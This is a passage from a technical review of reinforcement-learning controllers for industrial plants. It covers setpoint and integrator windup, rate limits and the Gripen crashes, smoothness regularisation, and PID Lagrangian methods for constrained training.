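The setpoint itself can wind up. Suppose a policy cools a hotel's rooms by choosing the supply air temperature, and an inner loop opens a chilled-water valve to reach it. On a hot afternoon the valve is fully open and the air comes out at 14 °C, the lowest the coil can produce. The rooms are still too warm, so the policy lowers the setpoint by 0.5 °C every 5 minutes. After 30 minutes the setpoint is 11 °C, but the air is still at 14 °C.

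Then the sun goes in and the rooms become too cold. The policy raises the setpoint at the same pace, but the valve stays fully open for the next 30 minutes, until the setpoint has regained the 3 °C of useless reductions and risen above 14 °C. If the lower load lets the coil reach 13 °C, the valve starts to close after about 20 minutes instead, but until then it delivers even colder air. In general, recovery takes as long as the policy spent lowering the setpoint past the limit, or longer if it raises the setpoint more slowly than it lowered it.

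Anti-windup in the inner loop does not prevent this. With the setpoint at 12 °C and the air at 14 °C, a PI controller with perfect anti-windup still has an error of 2 °C and is right to keep the valve open. The excess is in the setpoint, so the remedy has to act there. The inner loop reports when its valve is at a limit, and the software blocks further moves in that direction. For a policy that requests a change Δ in a cooling setpoint r, the rule is:

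r[k] = r[k−1] + max(Δ, 0) if the valve is fully open

r[k] = r[k−1] + min(Δ, 0) if the valve is fully closed

r[k] = r[k−1] + Δ otherwise

In the example, the setpoint now stays at 14 °C all afternoon. The first increase takes it to 14.5 °C, and the valve begins to close 30 minutes earlier than before.

The valve may take several minutes to reach its limit after the setpoint has become unreachable, and the policy can make a few more useless moves in that time. The software can remove this excess by keeping the setpoint within one move of the measured temperature while the valve is saturated. With air at 14 °C, the setpoint then cannot stay below 13.5 °C. The saturation report also needs some tolerance, for example starting at 98 percent open and ending at 95, so that it doesn't switch on and off repeatedly when the valve is near its limit.

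The policy needs the saturation report as an input even when the software blocks the moves. Otherwise, the training data contain many hot afternoons when the policy lowered the setpoint and nothing happened, with no input that shows why. The data should also record the change that the software allowed rather than the one the policy requested.

The wiring is usually simple. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) develops anti-windup for an underwater vehicle using only the actuator's input and output signals, which modern actuators often provide. The same two signals can be used to report saturation. Comparing them also reveals a stuck valve, which checking the command alone would miss.

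A policy that outputs the whole setpoint instead of a change to it can raise it from 11 °C to 15 °C in one step, so it avoids this problem. But operators seldom allow such jumps, and software that limits them must store the previous setpoint, which reintroduces the problem.

### Tuning the gains of a PID controller

The most conservative design leaves the PID controller in place and lets learning choose its numbers. The first section introduced the tuner of Lawrence and colleagues, a small network whose weights are the three PID gains and the anti-windup gain ρ. It computes:

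v = kp e + ki S + kd D + ρ W

u = sat(v)

Here S is the sum of past errors, D is the rate of change of the error, and W is the sum of all earlier differences u − v between the executed command u and the requested command v. Both sums are multiplied by the sampling time Δt. The term ρW is ordinary back-calculation with a tracking time of 1/(ρΔt) steps.

Training moves each gain by an amount proportional to

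(∂Q/∂u) × (∂u/∂gain)

The first factor is the critic's estimate of whether a higher command would have been better. The second is the signal that the gain multiplies, such as e for kp or W for ρ. While the actuator is at a limit, the second factor is zero for all four gains, because a small change in any of them does not change the executed command. W is also zero before the first saturation, so the anti-windup gain ρ is learned only from the steps after the command has come back into range. Training runs therefore have to include the whole recovery as well as the saturation. Mishra and colleagues, who tune PID gains for robot joints by conventional optimization, also treat windup as a routine condition that the tuning objective has to reflect.

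Lawrence and colleagues ran two simulations. The first had no anti-windup term and tested how often to change the gains. The process had a gain of 2, a time constant of 6 seconds and a dead time of 1 second, and the PI controller started with kp = 0.2 and ki = 0.05. They updated the gains at every step, at every tenth step, or once per episode (one complete test run). All three versions ended with about the same gains. The versions updated at every step and every tenth step reached their best performance after the equivalent of about 25 minutes of operation, but the one updated at every step passed through unstable gains during training and its reward dropped. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the method is "inherently stabilizing, both during and after training", at least for updates at every step.

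The second simulation added the anti-windup gain and used a process of three equal lags in series, with initial PI gains from a standard tuning rule. Training barely changed kp but changed ki and ρ substantially, and the controller then tracked its setpoint more smoothly than with the initial gains. Lawrence and colleagues show this in response curves but give no overshoot figures, so it is unclear how much training improves on a well-chosen fixed tracking time.

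Changing gains rapidly can make the loop unstable even if each set of gains is stable by itself. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) changes the gains during operation and smooths the changes by applying a weighted average of recent outputs. This prevents sudden jumps but does not by itself guarantee stability.

If the software stores the sum of errors and multiplies it by ki afterwards, as in the equation above, any change in ki moves the valve at once. In the cooling example, the settled controller holds the valve at 0.8 with a ki of 0.5, so the stored sum is 1.6. Raising ki to 0.6 opens the valve by another 16 percent of its travel, although the error is zero. The software avoids this jump if it instead adds ki times the error to the stored sum at each step, because a new ki then affects only future errors.

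### Reverting to safe gains

Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021), in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, let the tuner try bad gains but stop the trial early. They begin with a cautious PID controller that is known to be stable and record its squared tracking error over an episode as a benchmark. The learning program then proposes new gains for each episode. A supervisor adds up the squared error as the episode runs:

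E[t] = e[0]² + e[1]² + … + e[t]²

If E[t] exceeds λ times the benchmark (λ ≥ 1), the controller switches to the cautious gains for the rest of the episode. The poor final score goes into the training data and makes the program less likely to choose gains similar to the ones that triggered the switch.

The method was tested on a simulated process with a dead time of 10 seconds, a setpoint of 7.5 and episodes of 200 one-second steps. Each episode's score was its negative mean squared error. With three gains to tune, the worst episodes scored about −40 without the supervisor, while no episode scored below −20 with it. Both versions eventually found good gains. When the process gain then drifted from 0.3 to 0.5 over 1,000 episodes, the tuner's performance fell, then recovered, while the fixed cautious gains stayed worse.

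The published threshold of 15 makes sense only if the sum is divided by the 200 steps of the episode, because the first step alone adds 7.5², or about 56. Engineers who used the sum and threshold as printed would trigger the cautious gains immediately. With the division, the supervisor acts only after the equivalent of 53 seconds at the full initial error.

Lakhani and colleagues report that all "implemented" gains were stable, but they define these as the gains in force at the end of the episode, so every episode that the supervisor interrupted counts as stable. The process still ran on unstable gains until the threshold was reached. Their stability proof treats each controller as a fixed function of the measurement, which leaves out the integral term's stored value at the moment of the switch. A plant engineer would have to set that value explicitly.

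Actuator limits can also hide instability. With the supervisor off, the limits capped the command, so the measurement kept oscillating instead of diverging. A test that checks only for divergence would pass such a controller.

The tuner can also saturate. Nearly unstable gains produced large swings in the recorded signals, which could push the tuning network into the flat part of tanh and hold its proposed gains at their bounds. Lakhani and colleagues rescaled the inputs of each network layer to prevent this.

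Lawrence and colleagues adapt the response to saturation but do not guard against bad gains during training, while Lakhani and colleagues guard against bad gains but use a fixed anti-windup rule that stops integration at the limits. Both methods need many trials. In real time, the 2,000 episodes of the three-gain test would take more than four and a half days on the simulated process and nearly four years on a cooling process with five-minute steps, so most of the tuning has to happen in a simulator.

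### Adding the accumulated error to a neural policy

The simplest way to give a neural policy integral action is to add the accumulated error to its inputs. The drone in the previous section kept its offset despite such an input, but other teams have had better results. *Steady-State Error Reduction of Reinforcement Learning based Indirect Current Control* (Schindler, Broghammer and colleagues, 2024) uses this input in a policy that controls the current in electric motors. On a test bench, the policy performed similarly to field-oriented control, a standard method, in both steady-state and dynamic operation, even when the motor's parameters differed from those in training.

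In *Adviser-Actor-Critic*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn that an accumulated-error input can cause overshoot and oscillation. They use a conventional PID controller, the adviser, to shift the target that the trained policy receives. If the policy always stops a little short, the adviser moves the target a little further away. On a real quadcopter, the policy reached a roll angle of 5 degrees only with the adviser.

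This arrangement reverses the setpoint design by putting a conventional controller outside a learned one, and it has the same weakness. When the quadcopter's motors are at their limits, the adviser's integral term keeps moving the target. The adviser's published equation has no anti-windup term, and its stability analysis assumes a linear system, so a builder would need to add the blocking rule from the setpoint design.

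*Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* adds an integral term to the reward. That term does not by itself give the running policy any memory, so the steady-state offset can come back if a coil gets dirty after training.

### A separate integrator on the output

The alternative is to keep the integrator outside the network and add its output to the policy's command. Take the cooling policy from the previous section and add a stored term I:

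u = sat(r + 2(r − y) + I), where I[k] = I[k−1] + 0.05 e[k]

If this loop settles within the actuator's limits, it settles at zero error, for the same reason a PI controller does. With the dirty coil, whose gain is 0.8, the offset shrinks with a time constant of about 60 steps. That is slow, but it is fast enough because coils get dirty over weeks.

Removing the offset also uses up the valve's spare travel. At a setpoint of 0.8, the dirty coil needs a command of exactly 1, so the integral term I settles at 0.2 and the valve ends up fully open. If the coil gets any dirtier, the setpoint becomes unreachable and the integrator starts to wind up. The operator can no longer see the 0.6 °C offset, and should monitor I as a sign of wear instead.

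The integrator only has to correct the difference between the real process and the simulator, so a tight cap on I is often enough to limit windup. Suppose the coil is clean and the setpoint spends a hundred steps at the unreachable value of 1.2. The error of 0.2 then raises I by 0.01 per step, to about 1. When the setpoint returns to 0.8, the valve stays fully open for about 40 more steps. With I capped at 0.2, the command drops to about 0.6 at once. The cap has to be large enough for the mismatch the plant will develop, because any offset beyond it remains.

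Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid let the network decide what to integrate. In the design of Weber and colleagues, the network has two outputs for each actuator. The first, p, acts directly, and the second, w, feeds an integrator z:

z[k] = z[k−1] + TI w[k]

v[k] = p[k] + z[k]

u[k] = sat(v[k]), with limits of −1 and 1

Whenever the command exceeds a limit, the software adds TAW(u[k] − v[k]) to z. A parameter search gave TI = 0.31 and TAW = 0.66, so each saturated step removes about two thirds of the excess. Since w cannot exceed 1, even a network that holds it there with p constant can push the command only about 0.47 past the limit. At that point, the 0.31 added per step equals the amount removed. If w then switches to −1, the command is back in range at the next step.

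An additional penalty discourages large values of both outputs early in training and later fades to zero. The aim is for the direct part to handle transients and the integrator to hold the steady command, as in a PI controller.

### The converter and motor experiments

Weber and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In the first, a power inverter had to hold a 120-volt, 60-hertz supply steady while the load changed at random. In the second, a controller had to make the currents in an electric motor follow changing setpoints. For each simulation, they trained 550 policies with the integrator and 550 without it, using the same standard learning method, and compared the best of each kind with a PI controller. The scores below are the average square root of the error, where the error is a fraction of the voltage or current limit. Lower scores are better.

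| Test | Policy with integrator | Policy without | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter, 10 seconds of random load | 0.0322 | 0.0572 | 0.0332 |
| Inverter, steady state | 0.0273 | 0.0528 | 0.0276 |
| Motor, 1 second of changing setpoints | 0.0745 | 0.1443 | 0.0371 |
| Motor, steady state | 0.0473 | 0.1236 | 0.0002 |

The integrator lowered the steady-state score by 48 percent for the inverter and 62 percent for the motor. The abstract gives a reduction of up to 52 percent and the text gives 38 percent for the motor, but these numbers match the shares of the score that remained. Because the score uses the square root of the error, the errors shrank by more than the scores. If the motor's error had been constant, its scores would correspond to errors of 0.22 percent of the current limit with the integrator and 1.5 percent without it.

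On the inverter, the policy and the PI controller were practically equal in steady state, and the policy scored 14 to 22 percent better on three selected load changes. On the motor, the PI controller was far more accurate in steady state. Weber and colleagues point out that the motor test had no disturbances and that they had tuned the learning settings for the inverter.

The design probably explains part of the gap. Unlike the integrator in a PI controller, this one sums the network's output w instead of the error, so it stops changing when w is zero. A slightly inaccurate network can output zero while a small error remains. Summing the error directly avoids this, but the network can then no longer adjust how fast the controller integrates in different situations.

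Adding integrators also made training slower and less reliable. The policies varied more, some performed very badly, and the median motor policy was slightly worse than without an integrator. The results in the table therefore depend on picking the best of 550 policies, and a team that can do only a few training runs should expect worse results.

In a third arrangement, the controller chooses changes in the command and an integrator adds them up. *A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025) uses this to improve the steady-state accuracy of a predictive controller that works directly from recorded data. In reinforcement learning, random exploration added to a change stays in the command afterwards, which led Lawrence and colleagues to avoid the equivalent form of PID control. If each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the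 accumulated drift in the command has a standard deviation of 0.2 after a hundred steps.

Integral action may also increase actuator effort. In the fusion simulation of Xing and colleagues, the integral term improved tracking but raised the typical coil voltage from 24.4 to 30.3 volts.

### Learning the model and keeping the PI controller

Svedlund and colleagues use learning only for the model of the process and leave feedback to a conventional controller. Their method has four steps:

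1. Fit a simple physical model to recorded data.
2. Use the model to plan a setpoint trajectory that saves energy and respects limits on speed, acceleration and actuator command.
3. Compute the command that should produce this trajectory according to the model, called the feedforward command f.
4. Add a PI controller with anti-windup to correct what the model got wrong.

The anti-windup takes the form of a filter. With TI now standing for the integral time in steps, the controller computes:

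v[k] = f[k] + Kp e[k] + I[k]

I[k+1] = I[k] + (u[k] − f[k] − I[k]) / TI

While the actuator follows the command, u − f − I equals Kp e, and the second line is ordinary integral action. When the actuator is at a limit, I moves toward u − f, the correction it is actually delivering. If the feedforward command is 0.8 and the limit is 1, I approaches 0.2 and goes no further, however long the error lasts. This method is back-calculation with the tracking time equal to the integral time, the usual rule of thumb.

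One of the method's two electric-vehicle tests used a simulated 40-tonne truck that had to save energy without breaking speed limits or arriving late. The method saved more energy than two widely used reinforcement learning methods and needed at least 100 times fewer time steps of data. The fitted truck parameters were within 0.5 percent of the true ones even though the model ignored the motor's lag. The comparison somewhat favours the method because the fitted model had almost the same form as the simulated truck. A chiller plant or distillation column is harder to describe in a few terms.

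Planning within the actuator limits prevents most saturation, but a plan that uses the full range leaves the PI controller no room to correct. In the cooling example, the dirty coil needs 25 percent more command than the model predicts, so the planner should keep the feedforward command at or below 0.8, even though the valve can open to 1.

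## Limiting how fast commands may change

A command can stay within an actuator's range and still change too fast. Frequent jumps in speed wear out a fan's drive, a valve that closes abruptly sends a pressure surge through the pipe, and grid operators cap how quickly a power plant may raise or lower its output. Designers therefore limit how much the command may change per unit of time. This rate limit delays the commands it restricts, and enough delay can make a stable loop oscillate.

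### Ways to impose a limit

The simplest method clips the command after it leaves the policy:

u[k] = u[k−1] + min(max(a[k] − u[k−1], −R), R)

Here a is the policy's command, u is the executed command, and R is the largest change allowed per step.

| Method | Guarantees the limit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the command after the policy | Yes | The policy may not know about the limit |
| Let the policy output a change of at most R | Yes | Random exploration accumulates in the command |
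| Penalize changes in the reward | No | A strong penalty can keep the policy from learning its task |
| Train or build the network to respond smoothly | No | The policy may also respond less where it should respond strongly |

*DAMPER* (2026) notes that when a policy outputs changes to the command, the executed command is smooth by construction. The command still lags when the process needs a faster response, but the policy has at least trained under the limit on how fast the command can change.

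The form of a reward penalty should match the harm it is meant to prevent. Opening a valve by 0.4 in one step gives a squared penalty of 0.16, while ten steps of 0.04 give only 0.016 in total. An absolute penalty is 0.4 either way. The squared form therefore suits pressure surges, and the absolute form suits wear from total travel. However, *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports that reward penalties increased oscillation when rewards were rare.

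### How a rate limit delays the command

Suppose a policy swings a fan's speed command by ±20 percentage points in a smooth wave that repeats every 10 minutes, and the rate limit is 4 points per minute. At its steepest, the command changes by about 12.6 points per minute, so the fan cannot follow. It ramps up for five minutes and down for five, covering 20 points each way, so it swings by only ±10 points.

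The fan reverses when the command crosses its actual speed, which happens well after the command has peaked. Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, derive the lag for a fan that is always moving at its limit:

lag = arccos(executed swing / commanded swing)

For the fan this is arccos(10/20), or 60 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, which is 100 seconds. The lag depends strongly on the size of the swing:

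| Commanded swing | Executed swing | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ±6 points | ±6 points | none |
| ±12 points | ±10 points | 34° (56 seconds) |
| ±20 points | ±10 points | 60° (100 seconds) |
| ±40 points | ±10 points | 76° (126 seconds) |

A commissioning test with small steps would show no delay. The limit would have to be at least 12.6 points per minute to pass the ±20-point swing without delay.

Lag matters because feedback works by pushing against the error. If the push arrives half a cycle late, it acts in the same direction as the error and keeps the oscillation going. A loop's phase margin is the extra lag it can absorb before this happens. A loop with a margin of 45 degrees would risk sustained oscillation from the fan's 60 degrees of lag. The smaller fan swing also weakens the correction, which can help, but Klyde and Mitchell consider the lag the dominant effect.

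The effect of a rate limit can appear suddenly. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) considers a pilot and aircraft with a combined phase margin of 25 degrees, operating just below the rate limit. It estimates that control inputs only 10 to 20 percent larger can use up the whole margin, as a sudden added delay of 0.12 seconds would.

A rate limit that the controller seldom reaches may do no harm. In flight tests that Klyde and Mitchell describe, a pilot scored the handling of one very responsive aircraft better with a limit of 20 degrees per second than without one, because the limit softened the aircraft's abrupt first response.

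### The Gripen accidents

The best-documented failures come from aviation, where a pilot is part of the control loop. Saab's JAS 39 Gripen fighter is aerodynamically unstable, so its computer constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it flying, and the pilot's commands move the same surfaces. Two Gripens crashed, in 1989 and 1993, and Klyde and Mitchell count both among the accidents that involved rate limiting.

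SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), from the Swedish accident investigation board, reconstructs the second crash. During an air display over Stockholm, the pilot rolled out of a slow turn and briefly moved the stick fully to the right. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft's response lagged increasingly behind the stick. The pilot's corrections then came too late and required still more movement from the surfaces. Within about 2.5 seconds the pitching was uncontrollable. The aircraft stalled too low to recover, and the pilot ejected.

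The cockpit warning for this kind of saturation appeared only after the pilot had lost control. The designers had delayed all warnings by about one second to reduce false alarms, without analyzing how the delay would affect each one. A learned controller needs its saturation signal without such a delay.

The developers already knew that the aircraft could stall in this way, but they had accepted the margin because they assumed that no pilot would steer so hard. Saab's simulations of landings in turbulence had shown that pilots could barely keep control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2 percent of the time moving at their maximum speed. SHK found that the simulator understated the risk, because all three test pilots moved the stick less in it than in real flight. A learned controller's simulator can also understate the risk if its disturbances are milder than the plant's.

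Saab kept rate limits but changed how the software handled them. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), two Saab engineers, describe software limits that keep the hydraulic actuators from reaching their own rate limits, and a method that compensates for the lag that rate limiting causes. They give the Gripen's typical phase margin as 45 degrees. According to FlightGlobal, the revised software had 11 filters that limited the stick commands as the surfaces approached their maximum speeds and removed the delay when the pilot quickly reversed direction.

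### Limits added after training

A limit added after training changes the process that the policy controls. Suppose the policy requests a valve position of 0.8 and the limit is 0.05 per step. If the valve is at 0.2, it moves to 0.25, and if it is at 1, it moves to 0.95. The temperature may be the same in both cases, even though it will change very differently over the next few minutes. A policy that receives only the temperature would then get the same input in both cases.

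The policy therefore needs the last executed command as an input. The last requested command is not enough, because it was 0.8 in both cases. For a simple rate limit, the last executed command is the limiter's entire state. If the actuator has its own lag, the policy may need a longer command history or a position sensor.

In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) saw related failures with smoothing filters, which also make the executed command depend on past ones. When they added several filters to a trained policy on a simple tracking task, two caused minor overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. In preliminary tests, training with a filter in place also failed when the policy did not receive the history. With the history, it worked on simple tasks but not on their drone.

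The safest order is to put the rate limit into the simulator, add the executed command to the policy's inputs, and then train the policy. If an operator tightens the limit later, the policy needs new tests and probably retraining.

### Windup when the actuator is too slow

A rate limit can cause windup even when the command never reaches a position limit. An example is the cooling process from the first section, with the same PI gains of 2 and 0.5 but a valve that now moves at most 0.05 per step. The process has settled at 0.1 when the setpoint rises to 0.3.

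| Controller | Overshoot |
|---|---|
| PI, no rate limit | 11% |
| PI with rate limit, conditional integration at the position limits | 62% |
| PI with rate limit, back-calculation from the valve's actual position | 7% |

The PI controller's command stays between about 0.08 and 0.90 throughout, so conditional integration never acts. But the valve lags far behind the command, and the stored correction grows. Back-calculation reduces the stored correction regardless of what is limiting the valve. In the hotel, it cuts the overshoot from 1.2 °C to about 0.1 °C.

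*Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* applies this idea to steering a simulated underwater vehicle. Its rudder can turn 20 degrees either way, at up to 30 degrees per second. One controller adds integral action to state feedback and uses back-calculation on its integrator. The other has no integrator at all, but windup can still occur because the process itself responds slowly or is unstable. It corrects its command directly:

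v = b − Kaw(v − u)

In this equation, b is the uncorrected command, v is the corrected command, u is the actual rudder angle, and Kaw is 4. Solving for v gives v − u = (b − u)/5, so the correction removes four fifths of the gap between the uncorrected command and the rudder angle. The software should use this solved form, because with a gain of 4, using the gap from the previous step would make the correction oscillate with growing amplitude.

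Without anti-windup, both controllers became unstable in the test. With it, they followed the setpoint about as well as a model-predictive controller whose optimization included both limits. The predictive controller moved the rudder 37 percent less than the simpler controller without an integrator, and it could tolerate 1.45 seconds of added delay, compared with 0.12 and 0.37 seconds for the simpler two. These results come from a linear model with a single actuator and, according to the study, may not carry over to other systems.

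### Training policies to move smoothly

A hard limit on how fast commands may change causes little lag if the policy's commands rarely exceed it. Standard training does little to discourage faster changes. Shamass (2026) explains in *ZAPS-DA* that a vehicle's inertia averages out rapid changes, so jittery and smooth commands lead to nearly the same states and the critic cannot distinguish them. Mysore and colleagues say that networks seem more prone to jitter when they issue commands much faster than the process can respond. That is a reason not to make the control interval shorter than the plant requires.

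Mysore and colleagues' CAPS method adds two penalties to the policy network's training. One penalizes the difference between the commands for consecutive states. The other penalizes the difference between the commands for a state and a slightly perturbed copy of it, which reduces sensitivity to sensor noise. They measure smoothness as the average frequency of the command signal, weighted by amplitude. A lower score means a smoother command, but scores are comparable only within one task.

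They tested CAPS on a real quadrotor drone against a PID controller and Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose reward its developers had engineered for smoothness:

| Controller, in flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Smoothness score (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Consecutive-state penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
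| Perturbed-state penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut the current by 79 percent but increased the tracking error by 79 percent. CAPS also used a simpler reward, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference. The policy with only the consecutive-state penalty scored 0.056 in simulation, about twenty times smoother than in flight, so smoothness in a simulator is weak evidence of smoothness with real sensors.

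Later methods differ mainly in what they penalize. For example, Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, penalize changes in the command's speed instead of changes in the command, so a steady ramp costs nothing. Their method, ASAP, also pulls each command toward the one predicted from the previous state. Ahn and colleagues compared several methods with their own, CATS, which uses only the consecutive-state penalty and raises it gradually from zero during training. These are two of their simulated walking tasks, each with a different standard learning method:

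| Method | Ant: return | Ant: smoothness score | Hopper: return | Hopper: smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 3,656 | 2.29 | 2,658 | 1.16 |
| CAPS | 3,482 | 2.26 | 2,440 | 0.47 |
| ASAP | 3,588 | 1.38 | 2,780 | 0.44 |
| LipsNet++ (limits the network's sensitivity) | 4,283 | 2.26 | 1,878 | 0.54 |
| CATS | 4,251 | 0.56 | 3,002 | 0.22 |

Across all tasks, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63 percent on average. Increasing the penalty gradually matters, because applying the full penalty from the start on Ant reduced the return to 2,572, well below that of the policy without smoothing. The margin over other methods may be inflated, since Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for these tasks but took most of the other methods' settings from earlier work. Many of the differences in return are also within statistical uncertainty.

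How well a method works depends heavily on the learning algorithm. On a simulated lunar lander, *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) found that CAPS lowered the smoothness score by 61 percent. In Ahn and colleagues' tests on a lunar lander, CAPS lowered the score by 16 percent with one algorithm and raised it slightly with another. The Q-gradient study's own method, like that of *POISE* (2026), smooths the critic instead of the policy. On the lander, the study's method gave a smoother command and a higher return than CAPS.

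Smoothing can also help a policy transfer to real equipment. Ahn and colleagues trained policies to hold a robot arm's tip within 10 centimeters of a target for one second. The policy without smoothing always succeeded in simulation but succeeded on only 3 of 36 targets with the real arm. Policies smoothed with CAPS and CATS succeeded on 18 and 26 targets, respectively. The team did not use reward penalties or randomized training conditions, both of which might have helped the unsmoothed policy.

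Shamass offers a way to smooth a working policy without retraining it. A second network learns to imitate a filtered version of the policy's commands. The filter runs only on recorded data, so it can use future commands and adds almost no lag. In a driving simulator, this reduced steering jitter by a factor of 14.7, compared with at most 3.2 for CAPS, but lowered the reward by 6.3 percent. An ordinary filter that smoothed as much would have delayed the steering by about 0.84 seconds.

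None of these training methods guarantees a maximum rate, so the plant still needs a hard rate limit. The share of time the command spends at that limit shows whether the smoothing is working.

### Minimum on and off times

Compressors and many pumps can only be on or off, and each start strains them. Minimum on and off times keep a unit running for a set period after it starts and off for a set period after it stops. For large chillers, these times can reach two hours.

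A minimum off time makes an on-off unit start less often, but it widens the swing in the measurement. A unit that follows the earlier bang-bang pattern, with four five-minute steps on and one off, starts about 58 times a day, and the hotel's temperature swings over a range of 0.8 °C. With a minimum off time of 15 minutes, the unit has to run for an hour between stops to keep the same average. It then starts about 19 times a day, and the temperature swings over 2.4 °C.

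The policy's inputs should include whether the unit is on and how much time remains on the current lock. While the lock is active, the software should remove the forbidden choice from the policy's options. Otherwise, training may credit the policy with a stop that never happened. The training horizon also has to extend well beyond the lock, because stopping the unit leaves the plant without cooling for at least 15 minutes. Emergency shutdowns should override the minimum on time, but the minimum off time should still apply afterward.

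## Training under constraints, and how the penalty itself can wind up

Software can enforce a rate limit directly because the limit applies to the command. Many of a plant's other limits apply to results, such as how often a room may get too warm. Constrained reinforcement learning builds these limits into training. The usual method adjusts a penalty by adding up past violations, so the penalty can overshoot and wind up like the integral term in a PI controller.

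### The constrained problem

In addition to the reward, the learning program now receives a cost at each step. For the hotel, the cost might be 1 for every five-minute step with a room above 26 °C and 0 otherwise. Training then has to solve this problem:

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J is the expected total reward of the policy π, C is its expected total cost, and d is the limit, for example five steps per day.

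The simplest approach is to maximize J(π) − λC(π) with a fixed penalty λ per unit of cost, but λ is hard to choose. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tried 25 values between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated robot tasks. The best value depended on the task and the cost limit. Even policies trained with the best value from these trials could miss the limit widely. On one task with a limit of 25 the average cost was 4.75, and on another with a limit of 400 it was 506.

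Most developers therefore let λ adapt during training. After each round of training, the program measures the cost and applies this rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The adaptive λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and η sets how fast it changes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) justifies this approach in theory by showing that, with the right multiplier, the penalized problem has the same best value as the constrained one. The theory assumes that training finds the best policy for each λ, but in practice λ changes again when the policy is only partly trained.

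### The multiplier as an integrator

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this rule is integral control. The violation C − d is the error, η is the integral gain, and λ is the stored correction. The controlled process is the policy's training.

The max(0, …) in the rule is a form of anti-windup. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026) note in *SPPID* that without it, λ would drift further below zero for as long as the policy stayed within its limit. The rule has no similar limit on how large λ can grow.

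Suppose η is 0.05 and the cost exceeds its limit by 10 for 20 updates. Each update adds 0.5, so λ reaches 10. If the cost then stays 5 below the limit, each update subtracts only 0.25, and λ needs 40 updates to return to zero. During that time the policy may be too cautious and waste energy overcooling the hotel's rooms. If a multiplier of 2 would have been enough to hold the cost at its limit, the penalty is too high for 32 of those updates. Spoor and colleagues collected 20,000 steps per round of training. At five minutes per step, 40 such rounds cover 7.6 years of simulated hotel operation.

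The multiplier's influence also saturates. A large λ would make the policy change too much in one update, so Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. The cost then has a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which can never exceed 1:

| λ | Weight on cost | Updates to return to λ = 1, at 0.25 per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 91% | 36 |
| 100 | 99% | 396 |

Raising the multiplier from 10 to 100 hardly changes the training but makes recovery eleven times longer. This is the same kind of windup that occurs with a fully open valve.

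Long violations are most likely when the limit is tight and the untrained policy is far from meeting it. A limit that no policy can meet is worse, because λ grows throughout training. An undersized chiller in a simulated heat wave could cause this, so it is worth checking before training that full cooling meets the limit.

### Why training oscillates

The multiplier can overshoot even without a long violation. Suppose that learning to save energy raises the cost by 1 per update, and that each unit of λ lowers it by 1:

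C[k+1] = C[k] + 1 − λ[k]

A multiplier λ of 1 would hold the cost steady. With η = 0.01 and λ starting at zero, the cost climbs to 10 above its limit before it starts to fall. When it returns to the limit, λ is about 2, twice the value needed to hold it steady, so the cost keeps falling to 10 below the limit. The cycle repeats every 63 updates, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag in their training runs.

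A faster multiplier reduces the swings. With η = 0.04, the cost overshoots by 5 and the cycle takes 31 updates. But a very fast multiplier reacts to noise in the measured cost.

Adding a term proportional to the present violation works better. If g is the violation C − d, the multiplier becomes K_P g plus K_I times the sum of past violations. When changes are small from one update to the next, the example then follows the equation of a spring with friction:

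g″ + K_P g′ + K_I g = 0

With K_P = 0 there is no damping. With K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.2, the cost peaks 3.7 above its limit instead of 10 and settles without falling below it. Real training usually has some damping from the curvature of the reward and cost, which this linear example leaves out.

### The PID Lagrangian method

Stooke and colleagues' full method adds a third term that reacts to rising cost. After each round of training, the program computes:

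I ← max(0, I + C − d)

D = max(0, C − previous C)

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I I + K_D D)

The derivative (D) term raises the penalty when the cost is below its limit but rising toward it. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows an improvement. Because measured costs are noisy, the program smooths the proportional and derivative terms.

The experiments used simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost for each contact. The hardest tasks used a four-legged robot with 12 joints. With integral action alone, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. On one four-legged task with an integral gain of 0.01, adding proportional action (K_P = 1) damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. On another, proportional action reduced most oscillations to the noise level for any integral gain above 0.0001.

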